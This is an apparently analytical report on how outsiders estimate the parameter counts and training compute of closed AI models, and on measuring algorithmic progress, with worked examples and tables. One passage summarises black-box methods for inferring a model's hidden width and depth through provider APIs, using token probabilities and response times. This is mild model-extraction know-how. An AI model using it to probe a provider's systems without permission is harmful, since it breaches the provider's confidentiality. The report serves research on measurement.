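| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |

Nikolić notes that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same lower bound, 111 billion parameters, but this doesn't mean they are the same size. The bound is the size of Command A, a dense model from Cohere that all three beat. In Nikolić's own tests, four open mixture-of-experts models had the same bound, and their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion parameters. GPT-5.4 could easily be twice as large as GPT-4o, or half as large. The shared bound therefore doesn't establish his suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger and improved them through better algorithms, better data or more reasoning, which would be direct evidence of algorithmic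 progress at a closed developer.

Some errors lower the bound without making it wrong. For example, a developer might train a model not to reproduce books, and the model would then seem to remember less than it could. But a bound could be too high if a developer had trained on classic texts much more heavily than the developers of the dense models did. The method also requires turning reasoning off, so Nikolić couldn't test OpenAI's o-series or Google's Gemini Pro models.

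### Response times and token probabilities

Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. If a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, its scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who saw enough complete sets of scores could count these ways to find the width.

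Two research teams, one including Nicholas Carlini and the other Matthew Finlayson, showed in 2024 that this worked through the developers' own APIs. Their methods relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Major providers have since removed or restricted that setting, as Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

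Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, a method that needs only the probability of each token the model outputs and the time the model takes to respond. It infers the model's width from the probabilities, using the same mathematical limit. The response times help it estimate the depth, or number of layers, because every layer adds to the time needed to process a long prompt.

Width and depth give a parameter count if the rest of the design is conventional. For a dense model built like Meta's Llama 3, the formula is roughly

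parameters ≈ 13 × depth × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000. The first term comes to 7.0 billion and the second to 1.05 billion, for a total of about 8 billion parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, its estimates of parameter count were off by about 53% on average when the researchers supplied an accurate width, and by about 65% when NightVision had to estimate the width as well. For smaller models, the error was often more than 100%, because processing the prompt no longer took up most of the response time.

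These percentages compare well with a factor of 3.2, but they come from much easier conditions. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and a frontier model could be a hundred times larger. Where they could, Ellis and colleagues also took some design details, such as the relative size of different parts of each layer, from a list of known models. For a closed model, they would have to assume that these details match Llama 3's. They have not tested the timing method on commercial mixture-of-experts models or across different serving systems. Even among open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family needed a different formula for response times.

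A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't account for the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Two models with the same width and depth would have very different total parameter counts if one had eight experts in each layer and the other had 128.

NightVision is also expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the best earlier method. At $1 per million tokens, a single estimate would cost $400,000.

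### Do the estimates agree?

GPT-4o is a useful test because three of the methods have been applied to it, at least approximately. Epoch AI estimated from speed and price that it has about 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 65.4% in Li's revised study, which corresponds to about 390 billion under his formula, with an interval from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. These figures are compatible, though OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o and the researchers may not have tested the same one.

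The original GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters. The reported figure of 1.8 trillion is near the top of that estimate's 90% interval. But Li's central estimates make GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, while Epoch AI's estimate makes it nine times as large. The errors in Li's estimates are large enough to explain much of this difference.

The methods disagree about Claude Sonnet 4. Li's formula gives about 50 billion parameters, with a 90% interval that ends at roughly 160 billion, while Nikolić's lower bound is 405 billion. Li's estimate is probably the wrong one, because Sonnet 4 refused most of his harder questions. This also shows that an interval derived from open models can't be trusted for a closed model that behaves differently.

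| Evidence | What it depends on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and price | Mostly active parameters, and partly the total when batches are large | Uncertain by a factor of two or more |
| Obscure facts | Total parameters | Within a factor of 3.2 for 90% of open models |
| Famous texts | A mixture of active and total parameters | Lower bounds at 11–86% of the true total |
| Response times and token probabilities | Width and depth | Average error of about 65% for open models with 3–30 billion parameters |

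Li suggests combining his method with estimates from speed and price to narrow the range. This would work for a dense model, because both methods would estimate the same number. For a mixture of experts, keeping the results separate would be more useful, because obscure facts would give the total parameter count and speed would give a rough count of the active parameters.

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, but without a good estimate from speed, there is little evidence of what that number is. If GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters in total and, like the open models, uses between 4% and 16% of them at a time, it could have between 60 billion and 2.4 trillion active parameters.

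## Can the training compute of a closed model be reconstructed?

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of some closed models to within a factor of three to ten. These estimates are good enough to track the growth in the size of training runs, but usually too rough to measure algorithmic progress between two models.

An inferred size isn't enough to calculate a model's training compute, because the 6ND formula requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Tests of obscure facts estimate total parameters, and their estimate for GPT-5.5 is consistent with anywhere from 60 billion to 2.4 trillion active ones. If OpenAI trained it on 15 to 100 trillion tokens, its training compute could be anything from 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range of more than 250-fold.

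Even an exact count of active parameters wouldn't reveal the number of training tokens, because the ratio between the two varies widely. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, based on Epoch AI's compute figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba used 250 for Qwen2.5-72B, and DeepSeek used 400 per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because a small model is cheaper to run.

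The formula works well when a developer states the number of active parameters and training tokens, even if nobody can download the model. While still training Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta reported 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For most closed models, outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware, the cost or benchmark scores instead.

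### Chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

OpenAI reported in 2020 that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If utilisation was 50%, the figure would be about 1.7 times higher.

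For xAI's Grok 4, the running time is also a guess. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at about $2 an hour. Epoch AI warns that the estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 246 million H100-hours would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the usual 30–50% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which would require 57% utilisation or some lower-precision arithmetic. Its estimate for Grok 3 is only slightly lower, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, although the Grok 4 estimate assumes that xAI scaled up. The figures are not fully consistent, even though these are among the better-documented closed models.

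Satellite images can help to estimate a closed model's training compute, as with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, along with an outside estimate, to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles. Epoch AI used them to estimate cost, but they also imply a range for compute. The low ends give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, and the high ends give about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50%.

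Counting the chips at one site can also miss part of the training run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so OpenAI had to train it across several.

The estimate for the original GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, but the version of its database used for the 60× estimate of catch-up progress listed it as "Likely". A "Speculative" label would have excluded GPT-4 from that analysis, where it was the first model on four of the lines.

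### Reported spending

Dividing a model's training cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours used, and multiplying that by the chip's speed and utilisation gives the training compute. The best-known case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, as saying Anthropic told him that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

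At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, and $60 million buys twice that. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Most of this ninefold range comes from not knowing what Anthropic meant by "a few tens of millions". It's also unclear whether Anthropic was counting only the final run.

A company's total spending is much weaker evidence of how much compute any one model used. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Someone who knew only the budget and assumed a 10% share could be wrong by more than a factor of two about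 the total for final runs, and would still have to divide that total among several models.

### Why benchmark scores can't be used

When Epoch AI has no better information, it estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method known as imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

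To test whether training compute can be reconstructed, Epoch AI hid the known figures for some models and estimated them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is reasonably accurate for judging whether a model probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

But imputed figures can't be used to measure algorithmic progress, because imputation assumes the answer. Suppose that the reference models follow the formula that Ho and colleagues use, with algorithmic quality b₀:

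capability = k × ln(compute) + b₀

Imputation solves this for compute:

imputed compute = e^((capability − b₀) / k)

A researcher who puts the imputed compute back into the formula to find the closed model's own quality, b, gets

b = capability − k × ln(imputed compute) = b₀

Imputation always makes the closed model appear exactly as efficient as the reference models, however good its algorithms are. If the closed model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and was four times as efficient as the reference models, imputation would assign it 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and hide its advantage. If a researcher used the same curve to impute the compute of two closed models a year apart, the measured progress between them would be 1× a year, which means no progress.

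The errors in Epoch AI's test probably reflect real differences in efficiency. The imputed compute was 4.6 times the true value for DeepSeek-V2 and 1.9 times for Qwen2.5-72B, as one would expect if both were unusually efficient. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is widely thought to be inefficient, it was 0.7 times the true value.

Because of this circularity, Epoch AI's documentation tells researchers to exclude imputed figures from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can. Epoch AI also restricted the reference group to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which makes the estimates for efficient closed models more realistic but doesn't remove the circularity. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. It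 doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models either, because part of their performance comes from using more compute when they answer.

### Which estimates are circular?

Many of the published training compute figures for closed models from 2024 are estimates based on benchmark scores. The table draws on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus its later figure for Grok 4.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main basis |
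| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Reports about hardware and time |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Apparently benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Reported cost |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and xAI's statements |
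| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier models |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
| o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Judged to be above 10²⁵ |

The two methods give very different estimates for GPT-4.5. The imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below even the 9 × 10²⁵ that the hardware method gives for the smallest plausible cluster and shortest plausible run. With middling values for cluster size, running time and utilisation, the hardware method gives about 2.5 × 10²⁶, or four times the imputed figure. If the hardware figure is right, GPT-4.5 used much more compute than its scores suggested, and the imputed figure makes its training look more efficient than it was.

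Some compute estimates are indirectly circular. Epoch AI's reasoning about Claude Opus 4 starts from an estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute, which is based at least partly on benchmark scores, then adjusts for Opus 4 being a larger model.

Filtering on precision doesn't avoid this problem. Epoch AI's list labels both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus "low-precision", though only the Claude 3 Opus estimate comes from benchmark scores. GPT-4 and Grok 3, the starting points that matter most to the 60× analysis, don't have this problem because their estimates come from hardware. However, one of the analysis's checks added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably with an imputed figure. In that check, the rate for a score of 25 fell from 210× to 118× a year.

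### No estimate for the 2026 frontier

Apart from informal guesses, there seems to be no published estimate of training compute for any of 2026's leading closed models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. *Data Insights*, Epoch AI's series of short analyses, had no such estimate among its autumn entries either, although one covered the benchmark results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

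OpenAI has disclosed only a lower bound on the number of chips used to train Astra, and nothing more about its training. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that Astra's training was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100.

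Without the running time, knowing the hardware isn't enough for a useful estimate of Astra's training compute. A Blackwell GPU can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. If OpenAI used 100,000 of them for 30 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, Astra took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used them for 120 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, Astra took 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 13 times as much. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run would have passed the estimate for Grok 4 after about two months, so Grok 4 may well no longer hold the record for training compute.

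### Did GPT-5 take less compute than GPT-4.5?

Until 2025, someone could have guessed a new GPT model's training compute from the trend alone, since OpenAI had used around 100 times more compute with each whole-numbered generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP on that trend.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it would have been badly wrong to guess that GPT-5 took more training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. It says GPT-5 probably took less, because OpenAI had found a better use for the compute in post-training.

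Before late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use much more for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

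OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or to something larger, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Each post-training experiment takes more compute on a large model, and the training tasks take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding performance as "a big disaster".

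This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. Epoch AI doesn't give a chip count or a running time for GPT-5, and it says that the tenfold saving is a rough figure that comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. The argument is also partly circular, because one reason to think GPT-5 took less compute is that the new methods were efficient. The low compute figure therefore isn't independent evidence of efficiency.

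Still, a wrong guess about GPT-5's training compute would have greatly changed the estimate of algorithmic progress. At the average slope from Llama models, the gap in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to using about 500 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 took about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Grok 4's, then added compute accounts for a factor of about 5 and algorithms for about 110, or about 7× a year over the 2.4 years between the two releases. If a researcher had instead used the 10²⁷ FLOP predicted by the trend, algorithms would have accounted for a factor of only 11, or 2.7× a year.

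The trend would have failed for other models besides GPT-5. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, or more than 50-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the best-performing models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't always the best.

### What the final run leaves out

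These comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. By the standard definition, a smaller final run with better results is algorithmic progress. But if OpenAI needed billions of dollars of experiments to make that progress, a company with a tenth of the budget might not have been able to do the same.

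Budget shares probably overstate how many operations the experiments used. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that it added between 1% and 30% to the compute used to train the base model. The amount has also changed quickly. By one estimate Epoch AI cites, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would use as much compute as pre-training after eight months.

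The hardware method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts at tasks, which uses the chips' arithmetic less fully than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Ten million H100-hours come to about 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation but only 1.8 × 10²⁴ at 5%. An outsider who knows the total chip-hours but not how the developer divided them between the two stages could therefore greatly overestimate the compute.

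When a model is trained on a larger model's outputs, through synthetic data or distillation, its total training compute depends on whether the larger model's own training is counted. Epoch AI leaves this open. The choice can change the total more than all the errors in estimated utilisation. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick using outputs from Behemoth, which has 17 times as many active parameters. If both models were trained on the same number of tokens, counting all of Behemoth's training compute would make Maverick's total 18 times as large. That would overstate Maverick's total if Meta had also used Behemoth to train other models.

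Closed developers rarely say whether they used a larger model to help train a smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. Epoch AI reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic had not involved a larger or more expensive model in its training in any way. The compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore doesn't omit a teacher model's compute, although the figure is inferred from benchmark scores.

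### How the errors combine

To measure progress between two closed models, a researcher has to divide one uncertain compute figure by another. Suppose each figure has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of 3.2, which is slightly wider than Epoch AI's "Confident" label, and the errors are independent. Because these are factors, their logarithms combine like ordinary errors: the squares add up. The error in the ratio is therefore

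e^(√2 × ln 3.2) ≈ 5.2

It is less than 3.2 × 3.2, or about 10, because the two figures are unlikely to both be badly wrong in opposite directions.

For two equally capable models a year apart, with measured progress of 4× a year, the 90% range is 0.8× to 21× (4 / 5.2 to 4 × 5.2). The low end would mean that algorithms got slightly worse, while the high end is above the median of 16× in the catch-up analysis.

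| Error factor for each model | Error factor for the ratio | Range for a measured 4× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.8× to 21× |
| 10 ("Likely") | 26 | 0.15× to 104× |
| 31 ("Speculative") | 130 | 0.03× to 510× |

A longer gap between the two models reduces the uncertainty. If they are two years apart and the newer one seems to have taken a sixteenth of the older one's compute, measured progress is again 4× a year. With an error factor of 3.2 for each model, the range narrows to 1.8× to 9× a year.

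Errors that affect both models equally cancel out in their ratio. If a developer trained both models on the same kind of chip, and an outsider assumed 40% utilisation when it was 30%, both compute figures would be a third too high but their ratio would still be right. When errors are only partly shared, the factor √2 in the formula becomes √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors in logarithms. For a measured 4× a year, the range is 1.3× to 13× if the correlation is 0.5, and 2.4× to 6.7× if it is 0.9. Two models from one developer, estimated by the same method, are therefore a better basis for measuring progress than two models from different companies, as long as the method isn't imputation.

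An error in estimated training compute doesn't cancel out of the trend if it grows over time. Suppose reinforcement learning took 1% of the training compute for a 2023 model and half for a 2025 model. A researcher who counted only pre-training would get the 2023 total almost right but underestimate the 2025 total by a factor of two. This would overstate annual algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, and adding more models from the same years wouldn't correct it.

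A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the ratio of training compute between two of its models, without revealing the compute of either. The start-up Inflection did something similar when it announced that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI multiplied this by its own estimate for GPT-4 and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then raised the figure to 10²⁵ because Inflection's previous, weaker model had taken that much. The 40% could be right even if the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong, but Inflection, like Epoch AI, was an outsider to OpenAI and may have been guessing. OpenAI knows the compute of its own models, and its GPT-4 report already gave the compute of smaller training runs as fractions of GPT-4's.

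## Do the leading developers have efficiency gains that public models lack?

The leading developers probably have efficiency gains that public models lack, but outsiders can't yet say how large they are. A leading developer can use every technique its rivals publish and add its own discoveries, so its methods should be at least as good as public ones. To measure the difference, researchers can compare how much ability each developer gets from its compute. A few developers have also made statements about their own efficiency.

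### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They then fitted a regression that splits each model's result into parts:

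logit(score) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The logit, or log-odds, of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). The period effect is the efficiency that all developers gained over time. The developer effect, which the paper calls "secret sauce", is the advantage that a company's models share, and the model effect is whatever is left over.

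Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so any other effect can be converted into a compute multiplier, M:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The period effect for models released between July 2024 and March 2025 is 0.692, which implies that a typical developer needed about 7.5 times less compute for a given score than in the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency improved roughly 3.5× a year, close to the 3× that Ho and colleagues found for text prediction.

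The differences between developers are larger. The table gives each company's multiplier relative to small developers. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 61× | 41–92× |
| Microsoft | 61× | 37–99× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 9–57× |
| xAI | 13× | 0.2–950× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 0.2–550× |
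| Anthropic | 9× | 0.2–380× |
| Alibaba | 7× | 2–22× |
| Google | 6× | 2–19× |
| Meta | 5× | 1–23× |
| DeepSeek | 2× | 0.6–8× |

Models from the same company also differ in efficiency. Among the ten main developers, after allowing for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of the model effect uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from errors in the compute figures and from fine-tuning, rather than from differences in training recipes. On the mathematics test MATH Level 5, the gap was 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had aimed specifically at mathematics.

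Despite these differences, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without access to more compute. They think proprietary techniques matter more for improving small models than for improving the best ones.

### Do the results apply to closed developers?

The study provides good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but very little evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The estimated effects for these three are 0.81, 0.74 and 0.89, each with a standard error of about 0.7. OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient.

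The estimates are this imprecise partly because they are based on so few models. Most of the data come from a leaderboard of downloadable models run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A company normally needed more than three models in the data and at least one score above 30% to count as a main developer. Mertens and colleagues made an exception for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because their models were well known, so each apparently has three or fewer models in the data.

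These companies' models also used far more compute than the small developers' models. To estimate how efficient OpenAI is, the regression has to predict what a small developer would have achieved with thousands of times its usual compute. A small error in the slope then becomes a large error in OpenAI's multiplier.

The results are very different when the regression includes only the larger half of the main developers' models. Among these 61 models, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds. The table compares each company with Meta, whose models are public.

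| Developer | Efficiency relative to Meta, all models | Larger models only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 2.8× | 52× |
| OpenAI | 2.2× | 31× |
| Anthropic | 1.8× | 18× |
| Microsoft | 13× | 10× |
| Google | 1.3× | 8× |
| DeepSeek | 0.5× | 7× |
| Alibaba | 1.5× | 1.3× |

Among larger models, the three closed developers rank as the most efficient, but this isn't reliable evidence that they have a secret advantage. In the same regression, OpenAI comes out about 700,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, which can't be right, and Nvidia drops from first among all models to last among the larger ones. There are too few models per company for a regression to reliably separate a company's skill from the effect of scale.

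Microsoft and Nvidia are the most efficient companies in the full sample, but they aren't the secretive ones, since they released the weights of many of their small models. Their advantage comes partly from using larger models as teachers. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce", but don't include the compute used to train the teacher in the student's total.

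Among the main developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The retraining alone took about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 10^21.4, so the 50-fold saving leaves out all the compute used to train the original model.

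#### Did shared progress stop in 2024?

Taken literally, the study's estimates imply that shared progress stopped in early 2024. The period effect is 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for the following nine months. All of the 7.5× gain came between the first period and the second.

The apparent slowdown is probably an artefact of the data. Of the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 are built on 211 base models, and many are versions that other people fine-tuned later. The study dates each model by when it was uploaded. If someone fine-tunes a 2023 model and uploads it in late 2024, it counts as a late 2024 model with 2023 efficiency, which makes recent progress look slower.

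The shared gain also depends heavily on which models are included. It is 7.5× for all models, 2.2× for the main developers' models, 1.7× for their smaller models and 51× for their larger ones. Over 1.6 years, the last two figures correspond to about 1.4× and 11× a year.

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the slope had changed. If developers had found techniques whose value grows with scale, newer models should gain more from each tenfold increase in compute. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the third, but the standard error of that increase, 0.19, is larger than the increase, so we can't tell from these data whether newer methods scale better.

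Giving each developer its own effect helps with the selection bias Whitfill described, in which companies choose their compute partly according to how good their algorithms are. But it only removes differences between developers that stay constant over time. If OpenAI's lead over public developers grew between 2023 and 2025, the regression would mix that growth into the model effects, along with everything else that makes one model differ from another.

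#### Where the closed models' compute figures come from

The study takes its estimates of the size and training data of 16 models, including the large closed ones, from the *Models Table* on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues say these estimates are very uncertain, but they knew of no other source that covered the large closed models.

The estimates are rough, even for this subject. The current version of the *Models Table* lists Claude Opus 4 at 6 trillion parameters, Opus 4.1 at 2 trillion and Opus 4.5 at 5 trillion. It puts GPT-5 at 300 billion and GPT-5.1, released about three months later, at 2 trillion.

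The table also lists total rather than active parameters for mixtures of experts, which inflates the estimates of their training compute. The study lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters and 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP of training compute, which together imply around 120 trillion training tokens. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts that uses 4–16% of its parameters at a time, as many open ones do, training on the same number of tokens would take only 1.6 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

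The study's figure is also about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4.

Overestimating a model's compute makes its developer look inefficient. If the study's compute estimates for all of OpenAI's models were eight times too high, as the one for GPT-4.5 seems to be, OpenAI's multiplier would be about 84× rather than 10×, higher than Microsoft's and Nvidia's.

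### Does scale explain 80–90% of frontier performance?

For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In their decomposition, scale accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 counts as much less efficient by its company's standards than Llama 2 70B does by Meta's.

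The first row below is the published result. The others are recalculations with lower compute figures for GPT-4.5 and the same coefficients. The parts don't add up to exactly 2.5 because of rounding.

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Scale | Shared progress | Developer | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (the study) | +2.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (as much as Grok 4) | +2.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
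| 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (middling hardware estimate) | +2.0 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

If GPT-4.5 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grew about 600-fold from Llama 2 70B instead of 5,000-fold. Scale would still account for most of the improvement, as the study concluded, but GPT-4.5 would look less wasteful.

The headline percentage is less robust, because it depends on the model used as the baseline. The study attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale. Both numbers are consistent with a baseline model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 2 70B's compute. Over that range, scale will account for most of the gain in almost any decomposition. If the baseline instead has as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the share for GPT-4.5 falls to 74%. If GPT-4.5's compute is also set to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the share falls to 56%.

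GPT-4.5, which came out just before the data stop, is also an unusual model to end with. OpenAI followed it with GPT-5, which did better on many tasks and, according to Epoch AI, probably took less compute to train. A study that ended a few months later and included GPT-5 might have found a much smaller role for scale.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use when answering. Their analysis therefore excludes the largest known efficiency gain of the period, the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods. When they added back the ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

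#### The check without estimated compute

To check whether the uncertain estimates were driving the results, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models from the *Models Table*. The best model in the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. Scale contributed +1.5, more than any other factor, and they took this as confirmation that the estimates weren't driving the results.

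But the check has the same problem with mixtures of experts. It puts DeepSeek-V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND formula gives for all 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion for each token, so the right figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less.

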